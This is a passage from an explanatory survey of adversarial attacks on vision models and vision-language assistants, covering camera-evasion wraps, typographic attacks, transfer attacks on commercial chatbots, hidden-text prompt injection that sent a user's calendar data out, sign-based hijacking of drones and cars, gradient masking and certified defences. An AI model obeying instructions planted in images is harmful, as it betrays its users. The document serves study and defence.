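The wrap also makes the car easier for people to spot, and a witness would remember it. If Flock trained its software to recognise the pattern, the software could pick out the few cars that have it. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train on them, but any camera that stores its footage will have a picture of the pattern once the car drives past.

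### What the trial did not measure

The published accounts omit how often the team repeated the successful run, at what speeds and distances, and whether anyone tried it at night. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The trial also lacked a comparison with a plain wrap over the same bodywork and windows, so it can't show whether the calculated pattern hid the car or whether covering the windows would have been enough.

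A driver who wants to avoid being tracked has to get past many cameras. If a vehicle wrap worked on 90% of them and the results were independent, the driver would pass 20 cameras without being logged only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Cameras that share software would not fail independently, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Cluley and both Carscoops reports quote no reply from Flock. The earlier report, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), stressed that the demonstration was a single test. Swearingen also had an interest in the outcome, since he was raising money for a clothing line that week and soon passed $40,000. The trial still makes it plausible that a wrapped car can sometimes escape a current commercial detector, but it gives little evidence of how often.

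The cameras also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, and a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the alerts for stolen cars were false. Even a very accurate classifier could produce the second figure. Suppose one passing car in 1,000 is stolen and the system flags 90% of those. Among a million cars, it would correctly flag 900. If it also wrongly flagged 424 of the other 999,000 (0.04%), 32% of its alerts would be false. Police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after incorrect matches.

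Swearingen started the project after feeling uneasy about cameras at a protest and describes it as a way to "opt out of being tracked". The wrap would be just as useful to a car thief, and Flock would face the same engineering problem in either case.

Most people who object to the cameras use simpler methods than a patterned car wrap, as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who blocks a camera's view several times a week with a sign taped to a roof rake. Others cut the cameras down. The sign protects every car that passes while he holds it up, whereas a wrap protects one car for as long as the pattern works.

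### How CLIP assigns a class

The systems described so far were each built for one task, with a fixed set of outputs. Since 2021, engineers have increasingly used general models that learn from images and language together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) describes an early and influential one, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector u (a list of numbers) and one that turns text into a vector v of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web made the vectors for an image and its own caption point in similar directions.

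To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and the model picks the caption most similar to the image. If cos is the cosine similarity between two lists, the probability of class c is

P(c | x) = exp(100 · cos(u, v_c)) / sum over all classes k of exp(100 · cos(u, v_k)).

CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, a factor it learned in training, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. If one caption has a similarity of 0.28 and another 0.25, the first is about 20 times (e³) as probable. CLIP classified 76.2% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, about the same as a standard ResNet-50 trained on all of them.

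Hesse and colleagues' comparison and the measurements of CLIP's perceptual manifolds showed that broad training didn't remove the older weakness. This training also introduced a new one, because web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture.

### Labels written on objects

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP respond to the same idea in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If a picture of a thing and its written name activate the same neuron, someone can substitute one for the other.

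They demonstrated this with a Granny Smith apple. CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% and "iPod" 0.4%. After they stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "Granny Smith" 0.1% and "iPod" 99.7%. By the formula above, this changed the difference between the two similarities by only about 0.12. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

An attack that uses a written note needs no gradients, queries or printer that reproduces colours exactly. The attacker can write the name of any class, including one the engineer adds later. The note is visible, so the attack falls outside any small perturbation budget, but a label on an object seldom looks suspicious. People read the note too, but they understand that it is attached to an apple.

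A model that ignored writing would avoid this error but make many others, because the label is often the only way to tell a jar of salt from a jar of sugar, or one medicine from another. In a benign environment, labels are mostly true, so a classifier gains accuracy by trusting them. However, anyone with a pen can mislead such a classifier by writing a false label.

### Perturbations that transfer to commercial models

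Current assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer in sentences and don't choose from a list of captions. Their makers don't publish the parameters, so an outsider who wants to use gradients has to rely on transfer from public models. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues published a simple and effective method, M-Attack, in March 2025. It starts with an ordinary picture x and a picture of something else, the target. It then looks for a perturbation δ, with no input changed by more than 16 brightness levels, that maximises

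average over several CLIP-type networks g of cos( g(random crop of x + δ), g(crop of the target) ).

Earlier attacks compared whole images and tended to produce a vague haze, which commercial models ignored or described as blur. Comparing random crops forces recognisable details of the target into many parts of the image. The paper's title gives an "Over 90% Success Rate" against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

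In February 2026, the same group published an improved version and tested both on newer models.

| Commercial model | Original M-Attack | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 (Anthropic) | 8% | 30% |

The companies have since replaced all three models, so these rates may not apply to what people use now, although going from GPT-4o to GPT-5 didn't help. The large gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 is harder to explain from outside. Claude's image-processing component may resemble the public CLIP networks less than GPT-5's does, but the same rates would result if Anthropic had filtered or altered incoming images.

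An attack counted as a success if another language model judged the assistant's description of the altered picture to be similar enough to a description of the target. This is a looser test than requiring a classifier to output a specific wrong class. The attackers supplied image files directly, so the figures don't cover pictures taken by a camera.

Making a model describe the wrong object seems to be easier than making it break its rules. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 models, looking for images that would get open models to answer harmful requests. Their images worked on the models they were optimised for, but hardly ever on others, unless the models were nearly identical. This may be because many models learn similar representations of what a picture shows, but differ more in how they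 use pictures to decide what to say. Nobody has established this, and better methods might close the gap, as M-Attack did for descriptions.

### Words that a machine treats as instructions

Attackers can also exploit models that follow written instructions, since these may follow instructions that appear in a picture. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that the user doesn't have to be able to see the text. It used images in which a message appeared only after software had shrunk them for the model, the same trick as in the two-object pictures described earlier. In one test on a Google command-line tool, the hidden message led the assistant to send the user's calendar data to an outside address. This worked partly because the tool's settings let it act without asking for confirmation.

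A robot's camera can pick up such text from the street. Burbano and colleagues tested this in *CHAI: Command Hijacking against embodied AI*, published in October 2025. Their program searched for wording that would change a machine's decision, then for the colour, size and position of a sign carrying it. They tried the signs on systems built around GPT-4o and an open model, InternVL. The highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone following a vehicle, 81.8% for a driverless car and 68.1% for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. In the landing task, a sign could make the drone treat a roof crowded with people as a safe place to land.

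Most of these tests used simulated or recorded scenes, although the team also fooled a small robotic car indoors. The figures are the best results for each task, and the systems were research prototypes that let the language model make the decisions. A commercial vehicle might use such a model only for advice, or check its decisions against radar and a map. The 81.8% figure is therefore not the chance of stopping a car on the road. The rates from the sticker experiments similarly overstated the effect on commercially available cars.

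The model reads these signs correctly but wrongly follows them, whereas the stickers made a network misread a stop sign. Engineers can't fix this by teaching the model to ignore writing, because a car has to obey a road crew's hand-painted board that says "road closed, use left lane". Anyone who can write a sentence can now make a much wider range of false signs than the homeowner with his "30". More accurate reading makes this attack easier, because the model can then also read blurred or badly lit instructions.

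## How accuracy under attack is measured

To find out whether a classifier can withstand an attack, researchers usually attack it themselves and count the images it still classifies correctly. Suppose PGD fails to change the output for one CIFAR-10 photograph within a budget of 8/255. Perhaps none of the roughly 10^3,780 permitted images would fool the classifier, or perhaps one would and PGD missed it. For any attack, therefore,

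true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under that attack.

Salvatore and colleagues call their own measurements an upper bound because someone may later discover a more powerful attack. A weak attack always makes the classifier look better than it is, and running it on a million images instead of ten thousand doesn't correct this. Sampling error in an ordinary test, by contrast, can go either way and shrinks as the test set grows.

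Testing with several attacks gives a better measure of accuracy under attack, as long as an image counts as misclassified when any of them succeeds. Suppose a classifier labels every unaltered image correctly and keeps 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, but the two attacks never fool it on the same image. An adversary who can choose the attack for each image reduces its accuracy to 20%, although the two scores average 60%.

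Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot described the problem as a difference between testing and verification. Testing means running a system under various conditions to look for faults, while verification means producing a convincing argument that it will not misbehave under a broad range of conditions. A tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that at least n exist, but security requires knowing that there are no more than n.

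### How a defence can hide the gradient

Defensive distillation was an early defence that looked very strong in tests. Engineers train one network, record the probabilities it gives for each training image, and train a second network of the same design to reproduce them. In both rounds they divide the raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, and after training they set T back to 1. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that in the original results for one network, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to under 0.5%, and the gradients it relied on shrank by a factor of 10^30. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

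The tiny gradients explained most of this success. Because training divides the scores by T, the network learns to produce scores about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

Suppose a network has two classes and scores the true class 5 points above the other. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 1/(1 + e^5), or 0.0067. If every score becomes 100 times larger, the lead is 500 and the probability is about 10^−217. Computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format that can't represent positive numbers below about 10^−45, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack has no direction to move in. But multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which is highest, so every image, including every adversarial example, gets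 the same class as before.

This is called gradient masking. The defence hides the information the attack uses to search, but does not remove the misclassified images. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores again before calculating the gradient, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got 96.4% of digits classified as a chosen class. Their later search, which uses the raw scores, succeeded on every image under all three norms. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, it needed an average L2 change of 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for an ordinary one. Spread evenly over the image, even the larger change is less than three brightness levels per input, so the defence offered little protection. They couldn't explain why shrinking the scores did not make the fast gradient sign method work again.

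### The conference defences of 2018

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences with repeated-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on design choices that spoiled the gradient, and an attacker could get around each kind.

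| What the defence does | Why the gradient fails | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Processes the image in jumps, for example by rounding | The slope is zero or undefined | Runs the real processing, but calculates the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged |
| Alters the image or the network at random | Each gradient reflects a single random draw | Averages the gradient over many draws |
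| Passes the image through a long loop of computations | The gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous | Searches over other variables that avoid the loop |

The method used for rounding works because a defence of this kind has to keep the picture recognisable, so the processed picture g(x) is close to the original x. The gradient of the classifier f at g(x) is therefore a good enough substitute for the gradient of the whole system. It is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but the errors matter less over many steps.

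With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%, each within the budget its designers had chosen. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences, which had not spoiled the gradient, were both forms of adversarial training.

They also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient:

- One step works better than many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
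- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the success rate to 100%.

The easiest test for a faulty attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change each picture. An attacker with no limit could turn every picture the same grey, so if the classifier still appears accurate, the attack is faulty.

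Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not capture every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

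Simple image processing still looks like a better defence than it is when the simulated attacker doesn't know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read pictures of online shop pages. Under attack, accuracy was 40% with JPEG compression and about the same with added random noise. When the attacker accounted for the processing, accuracy fell to 8% with compression and 12% with noise. The test used only 60 cases, but the drops are much too large to be due to chance.

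### Attacks fitted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, without needing new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

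One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively. Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy under attack, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had weakened the adversarially trained network.

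Another defence was meant to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and checking the network's scores. It worked on standard attacks because they produce unusual images. PGD's images make the network abnormally confident, while Carlini and Wagner's search stops so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the class. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and made sure the match survived noise. The detector had supposedly caught 71% of attacks, but it caught none of these. In a third defence, the network's last step took the exponential of each score and then its logarithm. The two operations cancel out mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable, and the defence failed once they were removed.

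They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single method would have worked on all thirteen.

### A standard set of attacks

Few reviewers have weeks to spend on every new defence, but PGD alone is a poor substitute. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* points out that robustness scores are particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured, and whoever proposes a defence has no incentive to look for the settings that hurt it most.

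Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a fixed test that leaves nothing to adjust. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one uses random search without any gradient. The second version of PGD replaces the usual loss with a ratio:

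− (true class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the factor cancels, so the masking in defensive distillation has no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

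AutoAttack supplies the scores for RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, exclude classifiers that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop for each image, because no standard attack measures them reliably. They acknowledge that this may bias the ranking, but prefer it to listing inflated scores. AutoAttack raises a flag when its own result may be unreliable, and a separate column lists each model's lowest known accuracy under any attack. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 ranking, additional attacks lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, which is encouraging for the kinds of model the benchmark accepts.

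Defences can also be designed around a fixed test. Some recent ones add "dummy" classes that absorb attacked images and treat a dummy output as the corresponding real class, so an attack that pushes an image from its real class into the matching dummy class doesn't change the final classification. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack built specifically for these defences. Researchers still have to supplement the standard test by hand with attacks like this.

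### AI agents that build the attack

Language models can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce 1,000 adversarial images for each. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. The researchers found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the defences in only 46 to run. These gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 tidy versions written as exercises for students.

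The agent works in four stages: run the defence, make it produce a usable gradient, take one gradient-sign step, and then take repeated steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real research code in the first version of the study, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, so most of its failures came in the first two stages, before it took any attack step. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. These failures are therefore not evidence that the defences were robust.

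The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results than the first, with the strongest combination of agents breaking 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 alone breaking 30% of the real ones. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so current agents probably break more. In the first version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, while an expert might need days or weeks.

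These results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed recipe works on every defence, but an agent can read each defence's code and revise its attack. It would be reasonable to run such an agent on every new defence before publication. If the agent fails to break a defence, the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack could lower it.

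### Proofs instead of attacks

A certificate approaches the true figure from below. It is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the output for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof and a correct label, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Exact verification would close the gap. In many networks, each neuron is either on, passing along its positive input, or off, outputting zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can determine whether any permitted image in that case gets the wrong class. But if m neurons could be either on or off within the budget, there are up to 2^m cases, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and about 10^90 for 300. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one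 layer, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Croce and colleagues note that exact methods do not scale to large enough models.

Faster methods calculate a range for each neuron and combine the ranges, which tends to overstate what an attacker can do. Suppose one neuron outputs x and another outputs −x, with x between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero, but adding the two ranges gives a range of −2 to 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image whose classification no attack could change.

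Randomized smoothing, which several groups developed in papers published in 2019, avoids analysing the network's interior. It turns any classifier f into a new one that adds random noise to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common class. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each input value. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change to the original image smaller than

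r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in the L2 norm can alter the output of the new classifier. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326. Their difference, 4.652, multiplied by 0.25 gives a radius of 1.16. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes and the adversary moves the image straight towards it. Moving the image by 1.16 shifts its noisy copies by 2.326 standard deviations, which is just enough to bring both probabilities to 50%.

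Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the engineer estimates it by sampling. If all 688 noisy copies of an image receive the class chosen beforehand from a separate sample, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the network must be run hundreds or thousands of times for each image. Noise with σ = 0.5 is also severe, at about 128 brightness levels out of 255, and having to classify images through it usually reduces accuracy on clean pictures.

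### What a certificate leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small compared with actual changes to an image. Turning a single black pixel white exceeds it, with a change of 1.73. If the adversary may alter every input of a 32-by-32 image, the certificate covers a shift of about 5 brightness levels in each input. For a 224-by-224 image, it covers less than one level. The certificate gives no assurance about a sticker, a shadow or a photograph shifted by one pixel.

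The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Ghiasi and colleagues' "Shadow Attack" on certified defences, which makes smooth changes that are large in the norm but look natural. These changes move the image so far into a wrong class that the defence certifies the wrong label. The certificate is still mathematically valid, because small changes to the altered image wouldn't change its label, but it doesn't show that the image is genuine.

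Each certificate also applies to a single image. If 60% of test images have certificates, the engineer can expect about the same share of future images to have them only if those images come from the same distribution, which is again the i.i.d. assumption. An adversary who can choose the starting image will choose one without a certificate.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some researchers think the worst case is the wrong standard, because one harmful perturbation among 10^3,780 counts as much as a billion. The alternative is probabilistic robustness, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, define as the probability that the classifier stays correct under a random perturbation:

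PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution around zero.

An engineer can then require PR(x) to exceed a threshold, such as 99.99%, on every image. This is stricter than requiring a high average over all images, which is possible even when a few images fail nearly every time, but it still allows rare failures on each image.

Probabilistic robustness is a sensible standard for accidental changes. Camera noise isn't chosen to cause errors, so a designer who requires a classifier to withstand the worst possible noise pattern may give up accuracy to prevent something that will never happen. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about training, and their method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. Probabilistic robustness is also easier to estimate than the worst case, though it usually can't be calculated exactly. If 30,000 random perturbations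 of an image cause no errors, the failure rate for that image is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and a better sampling method can't overturn that result.

Probabilistic robustness can be badly misleading when there is an adversary. For the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs described earlier, random changes almost never move the score nearly as far as changes an adversary chooses, so its probabilistic robustness could be almost 100% while its robust accuracy was zero. Even an adversary who only guesses can exploit a small failure rate by trying often enough, like the seller who keeps uploading his advertisement. The result also depends on the chosen distribution, and the adversary can use a different one.

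Randomized smoothing starts from much the same probability but changes the classifier. Even if f correctly classifies 99% of noisy copies of an image, an adversary may find a tiny change to the image that makes f misclassify it. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that f predicts most often across noisy copies, so in this case no change within a distance of 1.16 can alter its output.

A test can also combine the two standards when an attacker controls only part of what happens. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign chooses the pattern but not the weather or the angle of each approaching car. A suitable test would search for the sticker that gives a car the highest probability of misreading the sign, measured over random viewing conditions.

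## Training for attack, its cost and when it is worth paying

An engineer who can attack a network can also use the attack to train it. In adversarial training, a program generates adversarial examples while the network learns, and adjusts the parameters to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over networks of a maximum over perturbations:

minimise over θ the average over D of [ maximum of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all permitted δ ].

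Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search for the worst change to each image, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on the changed images.

The earlier example with two inputs, A and B, shows how training for attack changes what a classifier learns. Among rules of the form "sign of A + cB", ordinary training produces the one with c = 10, which has 92% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 44% under attack. The rule with the highest accuracy under attack has c = 0, so it ignores B. Its accuracy is 84% on ordinary inputs and 79% under attack.

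### The training loop

The program estimates the inner maximum with PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used this loop:

1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8 brightness levels, then take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each against the current network.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.
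5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

The program has to keep generating new perturbations because those that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones. In step 4 it treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments.

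The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single gradient-sign steps at the full budget, the network learned to classify the narrow set of images that such steps produce but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because keeping a whole box of altered images around each photograph on the right side of the boundary takes a more complicated boundary than separating the photographs alone. Small networks that could learn handwritten digits by ordinary training assigned every image the same class when trained against PGD.

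Adversarial training lowered a wide network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was excellent for 2017: 45.8% against a 20-step white-box attack, 64.2% against adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against examples made on an ordinary network.

### The computing bill

With ten attack steps, now the common choice for CIFAR-10, each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. That estimate comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million artificial ones, and trained networks with 6 million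 to 316 million parameters. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = a/N^s + b/n^t + E,

where N is the number of parameters and n the number of images. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and n become. Both b and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

Their best network trained on 300 million artificial images, used more than 10^21 operations and kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. According to the formula, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate extrapolates to a billion times the computation of the largest run, so the exponent in 10^30 is very uncertain. If the true figure were a thousand times lower, training would still take about three years on those chips.

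The plateau occurs because the attack changes some images so much that their original labels no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that fooled their best network and found that this was true of about 10% of the attacked images. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. People would therefore score only about 90% on this test. The study was small, but it suggests that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is sometimes too large, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

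### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a classifier can learn a problem from a few examples but need many more to be robust. In their model, each input value is a class average, whose sign depends on the class, plus Gaussian noise.

Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, and each input has a class average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. An adversary can move each input by 0.5. A learner sees one labelled example and uses its input values, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the true class contributes about 10,000 to the score and noise typically moves it by about 2,500, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise and average about 4 in absolute value. The adversary can move the score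 by about 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000, so under attack the classifier is almost always wrong.

If the learner averages nine examples instead, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The adversary can then move the score by only about 7,800, and accuracy under attack rises to about 99%.

In the general result, the noise is close to the highest level at which one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly as

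n ≈ ε²√d,

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. No training method can avoid this, because the bound applies to every possible learner. The factor √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a standard ImageNet one.

The type of data matters too. If every pixel is either black or white, a classifier can round each one before using it, which erases small perturbations and removes the need for extra data. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty of robust classification largely to the amount of training data.

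A recent theorem seems to contradict this. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some member of the family makes no errors even under attack, then a number of examples proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / e

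is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate under attack of at most e, with probability 1 − δ. (Here δ is a probability, as in Hoeffding's inequality.) This holds for any distribution and any set of permitted perturbations. Ordinary learning has the same worst-case requirement, so robustness adds nothing to it beyond a constant factor.

Both results are correct. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the hardest distributions, for which even ordinary learning needs about V/e examples, whereas Schmidt and colleagues use a distribution that is very easy for ordinary learning. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs has a VC dimension V of about 3,072, so the theorem's limit is well above the one example needed without an adversary and the few dozen needed against an adversary.

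The method behind the theorem also differs from the usual training loop in that it trains a classifier on every subset of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Earlier theory had found problems that no method can learn robustly if it outputs a single member of the family, however much data it has. With m examples there are 2^m subsets, and the proof assumes an exact solution to the minimum-maximum problem on each, so nobody can run this on 50,000 photographs. A vote among a modest number of networks might still be worth trying.

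### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Even unlimited data might not remove the loss of clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the loss is unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong input, which equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak inputs, which lean very slightly towards the class.

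A classifier might have one strong input, whose sign gives the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak inputs. Each weak input has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, so it is nearly useless alone. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can move every input by 0.06 can reverse this average, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong input hardly changes, and its sign is still right 95% of the time.

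Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer rule escapes this. For any classifier,

robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − clean accuracy).

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The limit is 19 times the clean error rate, where 19 is 95% divided by 5%. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong input and the weak ones indicate different labels, and a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones. An attack makes 95% of examples look like that, but in these the strong input is correct, so following the weak ones gives the wrong label.

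Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered images serve as extra data. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, this benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real photographs differ from this constructed problem. In four image datasets, pictures from different classes were much further apart than the usual perturbation budget. An altered picture therefore stays closer to its own class than to any other, and a classifier that labelled it by the nearest legitimate picture would be both accurate and robust. This is a good argument against the idea that the data make a trade-off unavoidable, but it doesn't provide a way to learn such a classifier, which would require the locations of all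 legitimate pictures, including those outside the training set.

Another reply concerns the definition of robustness, which usually requires a model to give the same label to every altered image within the budget, even where the correct class probabilities change. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) points out that a model that knew the true probabilities for every image would then not count as optimally robust, and proposes a modified error under which that model is the best possible. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered horse is a practical case of the same problem, since a network that agreed with people that the image no longer showed a horse would be marked wrong.

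### What current robust models score

In practice, robust models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares the 186 robust models on the RobustBench list with ordinarily trained networks. The fifth column of the table below gives the average loss of clean accuracy against an ordinary network with the same or a related architecture. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss | Most robust model (clean, robust) |
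|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 93.6%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 95.5%, 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 75.1%, 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.8%, 62.1% |

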